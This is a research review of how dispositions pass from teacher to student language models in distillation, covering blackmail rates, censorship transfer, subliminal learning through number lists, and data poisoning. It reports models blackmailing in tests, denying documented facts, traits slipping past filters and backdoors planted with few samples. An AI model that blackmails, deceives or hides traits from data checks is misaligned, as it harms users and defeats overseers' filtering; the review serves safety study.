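The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every test. Training on its answers had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which then blackmailed in at most 1% of tests. The same kind of training raised the rate from 4.7% to 25.8% in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that had already had chat training. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left Nemotron's rate at 26.2%, while replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that seldom blackmails cut it to 8.7%. Google found something similar.

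In this case, a Qwen student taught by Gemma 3 27B did express more negative emotion than one taught by a Llama model, even after Conmy removed every answer in which a judge detected negative emotion. The effect was mild. The student trained on the filtered answers averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale, and most of the expressions that raised the average were very slight.

### A censored teacher with an uncensored student

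The clearest contrary result comes from CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells AI models to businesses. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 29 July 2026) reported that a student of a censored Chinese model had not become censored. The announcement also promotes CTGT's own models as accurate and cheap, so the company has an interest in reassuring customers. But it published its prompts, scoring code and models, so others can check the result.

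The researchers trained a student, GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI), on financial reasoning answers from a teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. To measure censorship, they paired each question on a topic sensitive in China with a similar question about another country. For example, they paired a question about the famine during the Great Leap Forward with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100 for censorship. Subtracting the score for the other country's question from the score for the China question distinguishes a model that avoids Chinese topics from one that is vague about every difficult topic.

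| Model, on the 76 political pairs | China-sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap over valid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Student trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Student trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

A student that had taken on a tenth of the teacher's gap would have scored about +4.5. Adding 76 pairs about economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at banks in Henan, gave a similar result. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was +32.02, while the gaps for the untrained model and both students were between +2.58 and +3.94.

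One weakness is that the student may not have taken on much that was specific to DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues found that, on every seed, the student trained on its own corrected answers did as well at financial reasoning as the one DeepSeek taught. If the model could improve as much without DeepSeek, the training may not have required it to become much like DeepSeek in any respect.

The experiment did not remove censorship from a model, though Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, suggests that it did. GPT-OSS-120B wasn't noticeably censored before or after training.

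### A censored teacher whose student did change

Conmy got the opposite result. His teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts it was asked about on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, the base model Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1% before training and about 35% after. Hardly any of the training prompts were about China. A filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training answers as sensitive, and the student still denied about 35% of the facts when Conmy left those 4 answers out.

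Conmy then added 660 questions about China to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen wrote the answers, but only about 5% when a more honest model wrote them. As with blackmail and role-play, replacing answers on the relevant topic changed the student's behavior far more than deleting them.

All 90 questions in his test are about topics sensitive in China, a weakness that CTGT's test avoids. A small model that has just learned to answer questions might deny well-documented facts about any country, through ignorance or a habit of contradicting the questioner. Testing the student on matched questions like CTGT's would show how much of the 35% was specific to China.

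### Safety and ability that didn't pass on

Less reassuringly, students can also fail to take on a teacher's good traits. Qwen3-32B complied with only 4.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but training on its science answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate from 12.5% to 21.0%. The science answers contained no refusals for the student to copy, and other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's existing safety training. Granite's compliance rate fell slightly, from 10.5% to 9.0%.

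Debiasing, which is extra training to stop a model relying on a misleading shortcut, also often fails to pass from teacher to student. For example, a teacher may have learned not to treat the word "not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other, but a student that learns from that teacher can still pick up the shortcut from its own data.

The best-known failure of imitation concerns ability. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The false promise of imitating proprietary language models* that students trained on a stronger model's answers copied its style more than its ability. Tang and Yen cite it for the point that imitating outputs doesn't necessarily recover the capabilities behind them.

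Since then, students have learned much more from their teachers' answers, probably in part because teachers now write out their reasoning, which gives the student a method to copy. Training on answers from Tang and Yen's three Qwen3-32B teachers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on unseen science questions from 36.5% to between 54.8% and 57.9%, and its score on subjects outside science from 38.5% to about 55%. The size of the benefit still depends on the student. Granite already scored 60.2% on the science questions and gained at most 4 points from the same three teachers.

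The 2023 result was not strong evidence that students don't take on a teacher's values. Accepting a small risk of injury may be more like a style of reasoning than like factual knowledge. If students copy style most easily, they could pick up such a disposition without learning what the teacher knows.

### Which differences could explain the split

The table compares the main experiments on text models that trained on their teachers' answers.

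| Experiment | Where the teacher's trait came from | Student before training | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yen, Qwen teachers | Researchers added it | Chat models | Correct science answers | Students showed 48% to 88% of the teachers' gap |
| Tang and Yen, Mistral teachers | Researchers added it | Chat models | Correct science answers | Students showed 1% to 51% of the gap |
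| Liu and colleagues | Researchers added it | Base models | WinoGrande, MMLU or GSM8K answers | Leanings passed |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary development | Base model | General prompts | Two of three traits followed the teacher |
| Conmy, blackmail | Ordinary development | Base model and chat model | General prompts | Passed in part to the chat model only |
| Conmy, censorship | Ordinary development | Base model | General prompts | Passed |
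| Yu and colleagues, censorship | Ordinary development | Chat model | Financial reasoning | Did not pass |

The Gemini experiments and Conmy's censorship result suggest that students can take on more than the artificial traits that researchers make unusually strong, since nobody had added the traits in these cases for the experiment.

Whether the student and teacher share a base model doesn't explain the differences in results either. Granite took on most of the difference between two Qwen teachers, and Llama took on Qwen's denials, though neither shares a base model with Qwen. A shared base model may still make transfer stronger or more reliable, but a developer can't rely on choosing a teacher from another family to prevent it.

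The student's starting point may matter more. GPT-OSS-120B had already learned to answer questions about China openly, and little in its finance training would have changed that. Conmy's Llama student was a base model that had not yet learned to answer questions, so it may have had to learn more of its behaviour from the teacher. But Tang and Yen's students were also chat models, and Conmy's blackmail result points the other way, because the chat model took on the trait and the base model did not.

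Different teachers can affect the same student differently. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of samples after training on human-written answers, 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and 54.0% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 5. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 caused little change in the name the student gave. A name isn't a value, but the result suggests that findings from one teacher may not apply to others.

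The range of the training data is probably the best single explanation for the two censorship results. In the Gemini experiment, blackmail depended on role-play prompts, though these didn't have to mention it. Conmy's 20,000 general prompts could likewise have included questions about politics or history whose answers taught the student to side with official accounts. He mentions follow-up work that points towards general political content. Financial reasoning offers fewer chances to learn this. Similarly, weighing evidence to answer a science question may be close enough to weighing a risk of injury for the disposition Tang and Yen studied to pass to the student.

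Nobody has yet changed only the training data in the censorship tests. A researcher could train GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to Conmy's general prompts and Llama-3.2-3B on DeepSeek's answers to CTGT's finance questions, then give both students CTGT's paired questions. If GPT-OSS became censored and Llama didn't, the data would be the likely reason. If Llama became censored even from finance answers, the student's starting point would be the better explanation.

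## How a disposition travels in data that never mentions it

Tang and Yen's student models trained on correct answers to science questions and learned from them to accept or avoid a risk of injury. The answers may have contained hints that a careful reader could find, such as a habit of dismissing small probabilities. They may also have contained statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader but change a model that trains on them. A developer can search for hints and delete them, but has no obvious way to search for these patterns. The clearest evidence that such patterns exist comes from lists of numbers.

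### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that broke a strict number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy never saw the instruction about owls, yet its preference for owls rose substantially.

*Nature* published the work in April 2026. In experiments with GPT-4.1, students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control matters because training on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

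Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's number lists, but the student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. They also had a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code write out its reasoning on math problems, and kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

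Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, and putting examples in a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably found anything. The patterns also worked only on some models, which is the strongest evidence that they had no general meaning. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

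The effect has limits even within one model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested prompted teachers with four models and found meaningful transfer in only one. It also found that a more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans", didn't transfer from a prompted teacher.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about one small training step. A simplified version, for squared error, goes as follows. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training has since changed the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output on the student's training data changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to shrink that difference, its parameters change by

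s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes parameter by parameter and add up the results:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The square is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs.

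A model with two parameters gives a simple example. Training has raised the teacher's first parameter by 0.3 and lowered its second by 0.1, while the student still has the original values. The model's output on number lists rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 higher than the student's. With η = 0.2, the student closes the gap by raising its first parameter by 0.02 and its second by 0.04. The second has moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but multiplying the teacher's change in each parameter by the student's and adding the results still gives a positive total: 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002.

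The theorem covers the trait the teacher was trained to have. If the teacher got its preference for owls from one small step that lowered the loss on answers naming owls, then the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student moves towards the teacher in every respect.

None of this holds if the student and teacher start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between the two models, most of which have nothing to do with owls, and closing that gap could move the student in any direction.

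The theorem is also limited to the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that holds near the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after that step, using a small network that reads handwritten digits and has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student had seen no digits, but it classified 55% of them correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

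At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction). When they removed the shared part from every update, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This suggests that a very weak effect can add up over many steps.

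### The trait as a direction inside the model

A teacher that has only been told to love owls has exactly the same weights as its student, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't directly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that covers this case. As a language model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a topic or mood. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love owls works mostly like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself.

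They measured both vectors. Write h for a model's activations on a prompt x, and average over many prompts:

teacher vector = average of [h(x with the trait instruction) − h(x with a neutral instruction)]

student vector = average of [h(x) after fine-tuning − h(x) before fine-tuning]

The student vector uses the neutral instruction both times. As the student trained on the numbers, its vector pointed increasingly in the same direction as the teacher vector. For a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers, the similarity between the two vectors stayed near 0.1.

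Blank and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the numbers passed on almost none of the trait, even with the instruction still in place. The trait did pass when they replaced the instruction with the vector. Adding the student vector to the untrained model made it express the preference, and undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. The researchers don't claim that the vector explains everything.

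The account correctly predicts some failures. For four of the sixteen animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the steering vector never got Qwen2.5-7B to express the preference, and students didn't learn it from numbers either. The account also explains why transfer usually fails between unrelated models. A vector for owls makes a model talk about owls, which any model could imitate. It also nudges unrelated choices, perhaps making one model write 7 slightly more often and another write 4. Filtering leaves only these nudges, which aren't linked to owls in a student with different weights. Steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under the same traits.

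In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of constant shift in models that handle images. They trained a student on number lists, then used it as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often, and a constant component of the student's change accounted for much of the shift in how it represented images.

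*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students based on five different models also came to like things similar to the teacher's favourite, such as cities in the same region or colours of a similar hue. That would make sense if similar traits have similar vectors.

Other researchers disagree about the vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as something close to a random network, which turns a bias into an arbitrary pattern that only a network with the same weights can trace back. As evidence, it reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. It also reports that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers did not. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues' main result, which comes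 from prompted teachers, and the disagreement is unresolved.

### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many directions the weights can change in. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when training changed all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction included. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instruction and 12.9% when the test used none.

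Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about rank. Lower ranks need larger learning rates, and when the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. Trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to pick up the trait. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened transfer, so a developer who adds them to prevent transfer may increase it. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple changes to the model, and that the simplest change that fits the numbers may be to adopt the trait.

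Two other teams have since found transfer with full fine-tuning, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But the results on prompts still hold, so a student could look unaffected in a test that begins differently from its training data.

### What can pass between different models

Cloud and colleagues' experiments suggested that number lists transmit a disposition only between models with a common base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a common base isn't strictly necessary, though it seems to make transfer much stronger. They used small Pythia models that share a design but differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. With the same model as teacher and student, this happened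 in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, it happened in 19%, with a median gain of only 0.8 points, though the largest was 61. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

The same researchers found much less protection in on-policy distillation, where the student writes text and the teacher scores it. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The researchers had screened animal words out of the text, but the teacher's probabilities cover every word that could come next, including "bear". When they left 43 animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student probabilities, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes.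 Pipelines that compare probabilities across the full vocabulary at each position, as DeepSeek's does, might pass on preferences this way even when nothing in the student's text refers to them.

A trait can also pass through open-ended text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B was instructed to fill its answers to everyday questions with love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Keyword filters removed obvious references. A second model, told what to look for, then rated each answer three times, and the team dropped any answer it marked as suspicious even once. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

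The surviving answers still contained hints, though. Asked for a colour that describes joy, the Catholic teacher said gold, and the British one described winter as "a grey, tweed cloak". Tweed is widely associated with Britain, so any model that has read enough could make the connection. Some students ended up preferring Lenin to Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy to Catholicism, and these near misses fit this explanation. One commenter on the post preferred to call this "subtle generalization" and expected a strong model to be able to spot it. In an informal test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the British and New York datasets and answered Russia for the Stalin one, but it missed Catholicism and Reagan.

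Distinguishing patterns specific to one model from associations that hold in the world is useful even if both turn out to work through the same mechanism. Other models may be unable to recognise the model-specific patterns, but those patterns should also have little effect on a student from another family. Associations that hold in the world can affect any student, but a good enough reader of the data has some chance of finding them.

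Tang and Yen cite research by Dang and colleagues showing that unsafe behaviour can also pass between model families through agent transcripts (step-by-step records of a model using tools), even after the researchers had cleaned the transcripts. The science answers in Tang and Yen's own work also passed a disposition between families. A worked answer involves many choices about what to mention and how firmly to conclude, so it could carry both kinds of signal.

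### Masking the words where two teachers differ

To find which parts of the science answers carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, an idea from earlier work on number lists. They gave the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers the same partial answer and recorded each one's most likely next token. A token in the answer is a divergence token if it was the most likely next token for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher. Only about 2% of positions qualified.

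Most of these tokens look ordinary. They included "spread", "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding teacher. The same word could be a divergence token in one sentence and not in the next. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of the places it appeared, so a filter that deleted particular words would remove many harmless uses.

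Tang and Yen then retrained two students with the divergence tokens masked, so the students still read those tokens but were not trained to predict them. For comparison, they masked an equal number of other positions at random. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

| Student | Masked positions | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
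| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, masking the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for Qwen and 64% for Granite, though these tokens make up only 2% of positions. The students' scores on new science questions didn't change significantly. In the earlier work on number lists, masking removed most of the transfer, so more of the signal in full sentences must lie outside the divergence tokens. The test counts only positions where the teachers' first choices differ, so it misses those where they agree on the most likely word but give it very different probabilities.

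For Qwen, nearly all of the reduction came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher becoming less careful. The student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 31.7% of scenarios with masking and 31.0% without it, so masking hardly helped in the case a developer would worry about. Masking would also be hard to use in practice, because finding the tokens took a second teacher with the opposite disposition, and a developer who doesn't suspect the model teaching mathematics won't have one.

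### Rewriting the answers

Paraphrasing should destroy the signal if it depends on one teacher's exact wording. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the Qwen3-32B teachers' answers, leaving the final answer line unchanged. They kept only the questions for which all three teachers' rewritten answers were still correct, then trained new students.

In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often than the harm-accepting teacher's student. The gap varied widely. It was 26.5 points with Granite as rewriter and Qwen2.5-7B as student, close to the 27.7 points without rewriting, but 3.7 points with Ministral in both roles.

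The rewriter also influenced the student, so a developer who uses another model to clean up training data is adding another teacher. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35.3% of scenarios before any training. After training on answers that Ministral had rewritten, it avoided harm in about 25% of scenarios when the original answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher, and about 8% when they came from the harm-accepting one. Ministral itself had avoided harm in only 14% of scenarios.

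This may be partly because paraphrasing changes less than it seems to. When Qwen2.5-7B did the paraphrasing, 63% to 66% of the words taken from divergence positions were still divergence tokens in the new text. A faithful paraphrase also keeps the original's reasoning, including which considerations it raises and leaves out.

### Closing one outlet after another

A developer might instead look for what a biased teacher writes too often and ban it. Kim and Choi tested this in *A balloon effect* (2026) with two small models, sixteen traits and six wordless formats, such as number lists and strings of punctuation. They compared a teacher that had a trait with a neutral one, found the character the biased teacher most overused at a particular position, banned it there, and had both teachers write again.

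Kim and Choi found that banning one sign of a teacher's trait can make another appear, which they compare to squeezing a balloon. A teacher told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit a little too often. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. A new excess appeared after the first ban in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and in none of 24 runs that compared neutral teachers. When they banned digits altogether, a teacher told to love snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. With that word banned it wrote "snai", and with "sna" banned it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

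The visible excess was a poor guide to what a student learned. Teachers that loved large, fast animals wrote more high numbers, and those that loved small, slow ones wrote more low numbers. Kim and Choi resampled the lists from a raven teacher and a snail teacher so that their average first digits matched, but detected no drop in transfer. Banning four features, however, cut transfer to 64% of its original level, and banning fourteen cut it to 26%, even though the difference between the two teachers' character frequencies was still 81% of its original size. The bans moved the excess elsewhere, but the student learned less from it there.

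These bans applied while the teacher was writing. A filter that only deletes finished examples gives the teacher no chance to express the trait another way. But developers often request a new answer each time the filter rejects one, until one passes, and this has much the same effect as a ban. The data could then pass every check while the trait showed up in features the developers hadn't checked.

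How the teacher got its trait also matters. Kim and Choi's fine-tuned teachers showed no chain of new excesses in any of 144 combinations. With the format's symbols banned, these teachers overused the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "ch" for chub, and banning that fragment ended the measurable excess. Fine-tuning had taught them a narrow habit of naming one animal, whereas the prompted teachers drew on what the model knew about the animal. A teacher that puts profit ahead of safety across many kinds of decision may be more like the prompted ones, even if it acquired that disposition in training. But Kim and Choi tested only simple traits, such as a love of an animal or a colour, and they tested how bans affect students with only one pair of animals.

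## What pooling does to one teacher's trait, bias or backdoor

Masking, paraphrasing and banning are all meant to remove a trait from one teacher's answers, but each can leave some of it behind. A developer with several teachers might hope she doesn't have to remove it, because if only her mathematics teacher puts profit ahead of safety, the other teachers' answers may dilute the habit.

### The dilution argument

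Suppose teacher k supplies a share α_k of the data, and training on that teacher alone would shift a student by t_k on some disposition, such as harm avoidance. If a student trained on the whole pool responds to each teacher in proportion to its share, its shift is

Σ α_k t_k

If one of ten equally weighted teachers would lower a student model's harm avoidance by 15 points and the other nine wouldn't change it, pooling their data lowers it by 1.5 points. If all ten would lower it by 15 points, the pooled data does too. Pooling should therefore preserve a trait that all the teachers share and weaken a trait that only one has, including a good one such as carefulness.

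The argument depends on three assumptions. The teachers' traits must be independent, so that one teacher having a bad trait doesn't make the others more likely to have it. The effect must be proportional to the teacher's share of the data, so that a tenth of the data produces a tenth of the shift. And training and sampling must not favour the majority, as DPO and low temperatures can when teachers disagree. Favouring the majority would help if only one teacher had the trait, but it would make matters worse if most of them did.

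### Replacing a harm-accepting teacher's answers

Tang and Yen ran the most direct test of this argument. They mixed science answers from their harm-accepting Qwen3-32B teacher with answers from the original Qwen3-32B. Both teachers had answered the same questions, so the researchers could swap answers without changing the questions. The table shows how often each student avoided harm, next to the score it would have if it fell on a straight line between the scores of students trained on the two unmixed datasets.

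| Answers from the original teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Straight line | Granite-4.1-8B | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 34.6% | 35.3% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 41.9% | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% | 44.7% |

All six mixtures scored above the line, by about 2 to 9 points. Replacing a quarter of the harm-accepting teacher's answers closed 57% of the gap for Qwen and 43% for Granite. When the harm-accepting teacher supplied a quarter of the answers, neither student differed significantly from one trained on the original teacher alone. When it supplied half, the Qwen student still didn't differ significantly, but the Granite student was significantly less careful, by 6.4 points.

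So the trait faded at least as fast as the dilution argument predicts. But the shape of the curve is uncertain, because results can vary between training runs by as much as these departures from the line. When the same researchers repeated the training in their main experiment, the gap between the two altered teachers' Qwen students was several points smaller on average. The six comparisons also depend on the same endpoints. If the students of the original teacher happened to score low, both lines would be too low, and every mixture would look better than it was. This could also explain why both students peaked at 75% instead of 100%.

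Another reason not to treat the result as typical of pools is that the original teacher wasn't neutral. Training on its answers alone had made both students more careful than before, so its answers counteracted the harm-accepting teacher's. Answers unrelated to risk might dilute the trait much less, just as general-knowledge examples did little to change the student's lean in Liu and colleagues' survey experiment.

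Both teachers were also versions of one model, and the experiment used only two students. The results support replacing a suspect teacher's answers with those of a more careful version of the same model, but a developer can't infer from them what would happen with four teachers from four companies.

The replacement had no significant effect on the students' scores for science, other subjects or general reasoning, probably because the two teachers were equally capable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a less favourable case, in which the only trusted source was the student model itself. The researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a biased teacher's answers with the student's own answers from before this training. The student took on less of the teacher's preference for an animal, but it also learned less of the intended skill. None of the mixtures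 gave a better trade-off between skill and bias than the biased teacher alone.

Results with number lists are similar. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers took 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal and replaced a varying fraction with random numbers or an unbiased teacher's lists. The student's preference for the animal grew with the biased teacher's share of the data. Even random numbers weakened the preference, perhaps because they answered the same kind of request.

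Developers can also combine students after training by merging their weights. Tang and Yen gradually moved the weights of the harm-avoiding teacher's student towards those of the harm-accepting teacher's student. The student made harmful choices more often as its weights moved, while moving them the same distance in a random direction had no comparable effect. Averaging the two students' weights would therefore probably produce a student that makes harmful choices at a rate between theirs.

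### When traits compete

The dilution formula also assumes that traits add up, so that a cautious teacher can cancel out a reckless one. Two studies have examined students that receive several traits at once, but in each study all the traits came from one teacher. They are therefore evidence about how traits interact in a student, not about the effect of pooling several teachers.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, told a teacher to love both an animal and a plant, then had it write number lists. A student trained on the lists took on the preference named first in the instruction about as well as if the teacher had only that one. It took on the second more weakly unless there was a lot of data.

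The researchers came closest to pooling when they combined lists written under the two orders. Students trained on the combined lists were much more likely to acquire both preferences. If two separate teachers behaved like these two versions of one teacher, pooling their data could produce a student with both teachers' traits.

When a teacher has two opposed preferences, the student can also take on one clearly more than the other. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, researchers told a teacher to love two colours and trained a student on its number lists. They tested 50 pairs in which the two colours changed the teacher's internal activity in similar ways and 50 in which they changed it in opposed ways. They measured how much likelier the student was to name each colour than a control student, whose teacher had been told that it loved two colours but not which ones.

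| | Similar pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the two colours' gains, in natural-log units | 3.05 | 5.38 |
| The same difference as a ratio | 21 times | 217 times |
| Pairs where one colour gained and the other lost | 22% | 58% |

In most opposed pairs, the student named one teacher's favourite colour more often than the control student did, and the other teacher's less often. A developer who added a cautious teacher to offset a reckless one might get a student that mostly follows one of them, and she couldn't be sure which. Testing with colours may exaggerate this effect, because the student had to name a single favourite, so naming blue more often meant naming other colours less often.

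Traits that look different in the teachers can also become the same trait in the student. When each teacher had only one favourite colour, animal or city, some other option gained more in the student than the teacher's favourite did in 678 of 900 cases. A teacher that loved vermilion raised the student's log-probability of "red" by 10.89 and of "vermilion" by only 0.16. A teacher that loved crimson also strengthened "red" more than "crimson". If the developer pooled data from these two, the teachers would appear to have different quirks, but both might push the student towards red. Nobody has tested the equivalent for values, but it seems possible that one teacher's habit of dismissing small injuries and another's habit of dismissing small financial losses would both make a student more reckless in general.

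### Whether share or number matters

The replacement experiments above kept the total amount of data fixed, so reducing the biased teacher's share also reduced the number of examples it supplied. The results can't separate the effects of these two changes. This matters because developers often add teachers without removing any data. If a developer has 10,000 answers from one teacher and adds 30,000 from three others, the first teacher's share falls to a quarter, but the student still trains on all 10,000 of its answers.

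Dong and colleagues found that, with only one teacher, a student picks up the teacher's preference more reliably when it trains on more distinct examples. With 1,000 number lists, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal grew more than its preference for any alternative for 2 of 16 animals. With 40,000 lists, this happened for 14 of 16. With fewer lists, the student often picked up a related preference instead, such as lions from a teacher that loved tigers. The researchers also fixed the length of training at 60,000 examples and varied how many were distinct. The preference was stronger when the lists were more varied than when a small set was repeated.

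They also instructed a teacher to be evil and trained students only on its number lists. Language-model judges rated 10.7% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 lists and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. People gave similar ratings. These datasets contained no clean lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding some would have offset the increase.

Poisoning experiments separate the effect of how many examples teach a behaviour from the effect of what share of the dataset they make up. Poisoning a dataset means planting examples in it that teach a model something its developer doesn't want. The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, which the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on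 datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The number needed depends on how the developer trains the model. In the 1,000-example dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting.

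Clean data probably helped so little because, in a shuffled pool, a teacher's weight on a prompt depends on which other teachers answered similar prompts. If only one teacher's data contain the trigger, that teacher has a weight of 1 on prompts with the trigger, whether it supplies 10% of the dataset or 0.1%. The student still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, but no other teacher's answers contradict it. Tang and Yen's two teachers, by contrast, answered the same kinds of questions, so every answer from the original teacher competed with the harm-accepting teacher's answers.

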